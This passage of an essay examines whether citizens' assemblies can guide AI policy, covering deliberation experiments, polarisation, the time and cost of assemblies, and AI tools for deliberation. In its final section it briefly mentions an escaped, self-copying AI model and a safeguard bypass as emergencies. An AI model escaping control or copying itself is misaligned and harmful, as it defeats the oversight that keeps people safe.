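If arguments have to survive objections, it matters whether discussion helps people recognise good arguments. The evidence is fairly encouraging for questions with a right answer. When David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of the small groups. Once someone in a group has explained the right answer, the others can see why theirs fails.

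Forecasting is harder, because nobody can demonstrate the answer in advance. In the Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world events that began in 2011, researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams that shared information and argued online. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the teams were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone in the first year. The superforecasters' poor record on AI shows that this advantage may not carry over to a field that changes unusually fast.

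Discussion can also destroy useful differences. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as crime figures. Students who saw one another's estimates moved closer together and grew more confident without becoming more accurate as a group. Joaquín Navajas and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem with a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. People first estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower on their own, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. The groups did not hear one another, so one group's error did not spread to the rest.

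Deliberative polls test whether people learn about policy. At one in Manchester in 1994, 301 people spent a weekend discussing crime with one another and with experts. Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell (2002) report that the share who knew Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. These changes may come more from the briefing than from the discussion. In a small Australian citizens' jury, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) found that opinions changed more while jurors were taking in information than while they were discussing it.

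The main worry is group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way move further that way after talking to each other. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. They met in ten groups, each from a single city, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and people within each group agreed more. On climate change, at least one side must have moved away from the best-supported view.

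Organised deliberation seems to avoid most polarisation. Luskin and colleagues (2022) examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 deliberative polls and found no routine or strong polarisation. Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, co-authored the study, so an independent test is valuable. Kim Strandberg and colleagues (2019) ran one in Finland, randomly assigning like-minded people to groups with or without a facilitator and discussion rules. Opinions became more extreme in the groups that talked freely, but the rules largely prevented this in the others.

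Most panels on AI have used facilitators and mixed groups, so polarisation is probably not their main risk. Members can still end up agreeing on something false if the speakers all leave out the same facts, and few organisers have checked for this. The Belgian panel's organisers tracked members' trust in AI. They could also have asked members a dozen factual questions with settled answers, including some that embarrass AI companies, and put the same questions to a control group that did not take part.

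## The charge of slowness

Testing what members learn would add to the time a panel takes, and critics of public deliberation on AI already think it takes too long. Their argument runs like this:

1. AI changes substantially within a few months.
2. A citizens' assembly takes many months, and governments take longer still to act on its advice.
3. Advice about AI is useless once the technology has changed.
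4. Public deliberation therefore cannot guide AI policy.

The events of 2026 support the first premise. Within three months, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and publicly released a model of the same class, and the US government issued an order against that model. A government that had convened an assembly on the day Anthropic announced the restriction would probably still have been recruiting members when the order came.

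The third premise is much weaker. Advice about whether a particular safeguard works goes out of date with the safeguard, but advice about how much worse a missed danger is than a needless delay does not depend on which model is newest. The conclusion also assumes that other ways of making the same decisions are faster, a premise the critics usually leave out.

### How long assemblies take

The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) compared 289 cases from 1986 to 2019 in which public authorities asked randomly selected citizens for advice. The average citizens' assembly had 90 members and met for 18.8 days over 47 weeks. The average citizens' jury had 34 members and met for about four days over five weeks. Most processes took six or seven months, including recruitment and preparation. A typical jury therefore meets on less than a fifth of the days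 in the process.

Assemblies also cost far more than juries. Česnulaitytė, in a chapter of *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, puts the average at about €1.8 million for an assembly (roughly €20,000 per member) and €67,000 for a jury (roughly €2,000 per member). The figure for assemblies is shaky because the database contains only six of them.

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate was more expensive than that average. Its 150 members spent October 2019 to June 2020 working out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 40% by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. IDDRI, a French policy institute, notes that strikes and the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted those nine months. The government put the cost at €5.9 million in its reply to a parliamentary question, Sitzenstuhl's *Coût de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*. That is about €39,000 per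 member. More than a third of the total paid for facilitation.

Five years later, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations unchanged and another 51% in modified form. Some of the modifications were large. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. The government preferred incentives to regulation, and it responded better to detailed recommendations than to general ones. Panels on AI may therefore have less influence if their recommendations are vague, like the Swiss assembly's request for checks on "ethical compliance", which it did not define.

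The UK government tried to move much faster in 2003, when it held a public debate called GM Nation? on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. It first set a budget of £250,000 and a deadline of the end of June. Eleven of its scientific advisers protested, and the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, doubled the budget and extended the deadline to the end of September, as Hagan reported in *UK extends GM crops debate deadline*. In an Open University programme, one organiser recalls that neither concession was "won easily". Michael Meacher, then an environment minister, says in the same programme that the government did not really want too many people to join the debate.

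The public phase lasted six weeks and involved 675 meetings and over 36,000 written responses. McCarthy reported in *GM crops?* (2003) that these revealed deep hostility to the technology across the population. But anyone could attend, so people with strong views were more likely to come. The official evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, commissioned an opinion survey straight afterwards and found that only 36% of people opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The public phase also ended before the results of three years of farm trials came out. The evaluators judged the debate innovative but seriously flawed, and one of them told FoodNavigator that such exercises should not be rushed.

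In March 2004 the government approved one type of maize in principle and refused two other crops, mainly because the farm trials had found that growing them harmed wildlife. The maize's developer soon withdrew it. The debate may have influenced the companies, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the trials and the market.

More recent practice suggests that organisers can save time without giving up random selection. The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience brought together about 150 people from all 27 EU countries for three sessions over three months. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*, they finished on 22 November 2026 with 23 recommendations, and AI was one of their main topics. The three months do not include preparation, and the Commission had organised several such panels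 before. It is too early to know what the Commission will do with the advice, but the European Policy Centre (2023) found little follow-up to the citizens' recommendations a year after an earlier exercise, the Conference on the Future of Europe, had ended.

Uptake looks better than that across many processes. In 76% of the 55 cases for which the OECD found implementation data, authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11% they carried out none. But these 55 are only about a fifth of the cases in the database, and authorities that ignore their citizens' advice have little reason to publish the fact. The OECD also says researchers still need to find out whether authorities mainly accept proposals that suit their existing plans.

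### Waiting for an answer

Critics who call assemblies slow often count the time an authority takes to respond afterward. In four well-known cases, the response took longer than the deliberation.

| Case | Public deliberation | Time to the main official response |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, abortion | 5 months, ending April 2017 | 13 months, to the referendum |
| France, climate | 9 months, ending June 2020 | 14 months, to the climate law |
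| Melbourne, ten-year budget | 4 months, in 2014 | 7 months, to the council's plan |
| UK, GM crops | 6 weeks, ending July 2003 | Nearly 8 months, to the decision on which crops to allow |

Some of the delay was spent on useful work. Ireland could not change its constitution without a bill and a referendum. Melbourne's council considered the advice of 43 residents on a plan worth 5 billion Australian dollars, accepted 10 of their 11 recommendations, and explained its decisions in an annex to the plan. Many members of France's convention were disappointed that visible policies took so long. Graham Smith, who co-wrote the study of the convention's impact, told the consultancy Missions Publiques that ambitious measures often take years to become law.

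The authority's delay in acting on advice can matter more than the citizens' delay in producing it. Suppose advice stays useful for *S* months after the citizens start work, they take *D* months to produce it, and the authority takes *R* months to act on it. The advice is then in use for *S* − *D* − *R* months. Let *D* be 7 and *R* be 12, which are invented figures but close to the real ones. A recommendation about a technical test that becomes obsolete after a year is never in use, since 12 − 7 − 12 is negative. A judgment about acceptable risk that holds for five years is in use for 41 months. If the organisers shortened their work by two months, the judgment would be in use for 43 months. If the authority instead kept a promise to act within three months, it would be in use for at least 50.

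Five years may be optimistic for AI, because the amount of risk people accept can reasonably change when the benefits grow or a new danger appears. An assembly could allow for this by naming the events that should reopen its decision, such as evidence that a model can copy itself to other computers.

The good practice principles that Chwalisz summarises in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* already include a public commitment by authorities to respond "in a timely manner". A fixed date would be better. Setting one would require almost no resources and would probably save more time than any change to the meetings.

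### How fast are the alternatives?

Expert assessment can be very slow when a lot depends on the result. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency began to reassess the health risks of dioxin, the chemical researchers fed to rats in the study Heather Douglas discussed. It published a draft in 1994, and its outside reviewers asked for more work. In 2006, a committee of the National Academies criticised how the agency had estimated cancer risk at low doses, where data are scarce and the answer depends heavily on which curve the analyst assumes. In 2012, after 21 years, the agency published its findings on effects other than cancer and put off the part on cancer. Dioxin is an extreme case, but it shows that leaving a question to experts does not guarantee a quick answer when the evidence leaves a choice open and people have strong reasons to contest it.

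Experts can work quickly on a narrower question, as when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic announced it. Estimating broader risks takes longer. The experts in the Delphi study on AI took about as long to estimate 24 risks as the European panel took to agree on 23 recommendations.

Legislation is also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the EU institutions agreed on it in December 2023, and it came into force in August 2024. Most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The first of these duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and legislators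 had to add rules for general-purpose models while still arguing about the rest.

If the EU had stopped all other work on the Act for seven months to hear from an assembly, it would have lengthened that period by about 9%. It could have held the assembly during the negotiations without adding any time. The Belgian citizens' panel on AI took only three weekends, and missed the Act because the ministry convened it too late.

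Voluntary agreements are the fastest route. President Trump and the AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. At the usual pace, an assembly that started work on the day of the signing would have reported in April or May.

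The critics are right about this case, since no ordinary assembly could have advised on the first version of the standards. But the accord is quick partly because few parties had to agree and because hiring an auditor does not require anyone to decide how much risk the public should bear. The parties will probably also revise their first standards, and an assembly that began now could report in time for a revision in the second half of 2027.

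### Deciding before the emergency

One remedy is to have citizens set limits before officials need them, as in Xiyue's division of labour between assemblies and officials. Hospitals have a similar problem when they run short of equipment. Between 2012 and 2014, researchers in Maryland held forums in which more than 300 residents discussed who should get a ventilator if a disaster left too few. Many favoured giving priority to the patients most likely to survive. The forums took two years, which would have been far too long during an epidemic, but they finished well before Covid-19 made the question urgent.

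Advance limits work only if the people who set them foresee roughly the right kind of event. An assembly that met in 2023 might have tied its limit to the computing power used in training, as legislators did, and missed models that became dangerous in some other way. An assembly would do better to describe the harm it wants to prevent and let engineers choose the tests for it, because the tests can then change without a new assembly.

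Officials could also exploit the word "emergency". A limit is much harder to evade if it specifies who may declare an emergency and when the declaration ends. For example, an assembly could have recommended that any order suspending a model lapse after 14 days unless the government publishes its reasons. Under that rule, the US government would have had to explain its June 2026 order, which lasted 18 days, or let it lapse four days earlier.

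### Standing assemblies

Each one-off assembly needs a new budget, team and lottery and several months of preparation, and its members spend their first sessions learning the basics. A permanent body avoids most of this. According to the OECD's *Innovative public participation*, the number of cases in which governments had made deliberation a regular part of their institutions rose from 22 in 2020 to 41 in 2023, mostly at local or regional level.

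In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a council of 24 citizens serves for 18 months. It chooses topics and convenes separate citizens' panels to discuss them, so the people who set the agenda do not write the recommendations. In Toronto, the Planning Review Panel had about 30 residents, who advised the city on planning for two years and met for around 11 days in all. The Toronto design suits AI better when speed matters, because members who already know how a model is tested could take up a new question within weeks. The Belgian design protects better against sponsors writing their own questions, a weakness of several of the AI panels.

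A permanent panel also creates risks that a short one avoids. Organisers often keep members' names private until a process ends so that interest groups cannot target them, but keeping them private for two years is harder. Members also become less typical of the public as they learn, which strengthens Cristina Lafont's objection to letting assemblies make binding decisions for everyone else. Replacing a third of the members every eight months would limit both problems, though each new group would need time to learn.

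Governments can avoid starting late without a permanent body. Chwalisz describes two other routes. Governments can require a deliberative process under certain conditions, such as before a referendum, or let citizens demand one by collecting enough signatures. A law on AI could require a panel before any agency loosens a risk limit. The agency would then know in advance to plan for the panel, and no minister could avoid one by claiming there was no time.

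The global assembly on the pace of AI that Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang propose would benefit most from being permanent, since its organisers would have to recruit in many countries and work in many languages. It would also be the hardest to make permanent, because no world government exists to pay for it every year.

### Can AI speed up deliberation?

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with a system they called the "Habermas Machine", after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups in the UK each wrote an opinion on a disputed political question, and a language model used each group's opinions to draft several statements the group might endorse. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose the winner in a simulated vote. The members then criticised the winning statement,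 and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The system used a language model from 2022, so one built today would almost certainly write better statements. However, members never talked to one another, and a better model would not change that. The system also did not check whether the opinions were true, so a group could agree on a false belief as easily as on a true one.

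By 2026, advocates of assemblies were asking how such tools affect the people who use them. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, published by DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) accept that assemblies are slow, expensive and hard to scale. But they argue that people also take part to practise skills such as listening, giving reasons and working through conflict, and that a tool which does this work for them weakens citizens even as it makes the process smoother. Their test is whether people keep the ability once the tool is gone, as someone who has trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic without it.

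They sort the uses of AI by how much each takes away from the participants. Transcription, translation and scheduling save time and take away almost nothing. A first draft of a summary takes over some of the members' work, which may be acceptable if the members then revise it. They think AI should not interpret the discussion, moderate it or stand in for meeting other people. Their list of harmful uses includes systems that generate a consensus without any human encounter, a description that fits the Habermas Machine.

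Chwalisz and colleagues admit that few tools have been through the test they propose, so their classification rests mostly on reasoning. They also leave open what to do when a tool produces a better recommendation that the members understand but could not have written. A legislature that needs a limit on AI risk might reasonably accept some loss of practice for a clearly better answer. It should worry more about a recommendation that members approve without understanding, because they could not defend it to the public.

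A better use of AI comes from Japan, where organisers have used a tool called Cartographer after expert talks. Each participant first answers the tool's questions about what they think and do not yet understand. The group looks at all the answers before anyone speaks, so the most confident person has less influence over where the discussion starts. The tool may improve the meeting without shortening it.

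None of these tools does much about the longest delays. If a typical jury meets for four days in a process of six or seven months, halving the meetings would save only two days. AI could save more time in the preparation, for instance by drafting the briefing documents, which one handbook says should be 50 to 200 pages long. When the jury's subject is AI, however, the model that drafts the briefing may come from a company whose conduct the jurors are about to judge. Organisers would need independent people to check what the draft leaves out, which would take up some of the time saved.

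The quickest method is to replace the people with a simulation, as some companies do when they build synthetic populations from behavioural data and ask them what the public would think. Chwalisz and colleagues object that such a population learns nothing and that its answers largely average the views people already hold, whereas members of an assembly can change a proposal once they understand its weaknesses. Simulations may also be inaccurate, since SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes gave much lower estimates than human ones. A simulated public could help organisers test their questions before an assembly meets, but nobody should report its answers as the public's.

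### Decisions that cannot wait

The OECD advises against using deliberative processes for urgent decisions, problems at a late stage when few solutions remain, national security issues, and questions with only two answers. Several decisions about AI are urgent. Engineers have to shut down an escaped copy of a model within hours. A company that learns of a serious bypass has to decide within days whether to suspend the model, and a government may have to decide as quickly whether to order the suspension. A standing panel might answer a simple question in several weeks, but not in several days.

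The exclusion of national security needs more care. Governments increasingly treat advanced AI as a security matter, so a broad reading of the exclusion would remove nearly every important decision about AI from public discussion. The details of a weakness that attackers could exploit have to stay secret, but citizens don't need classified evidence to discuss how much risk of an attack the public should bear for the sake of faster progress.

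The advice against putting yes-or-no questions to an assembly also excludes less than it seems to. It rules out asking whether a company may release a particular model next week, but there would be no time to hold an assembly on that anyway. Legislators can still ask citizens how much evidence a company must produce before any release, since that question has many possible answers and can be asked long before the next model is ready.
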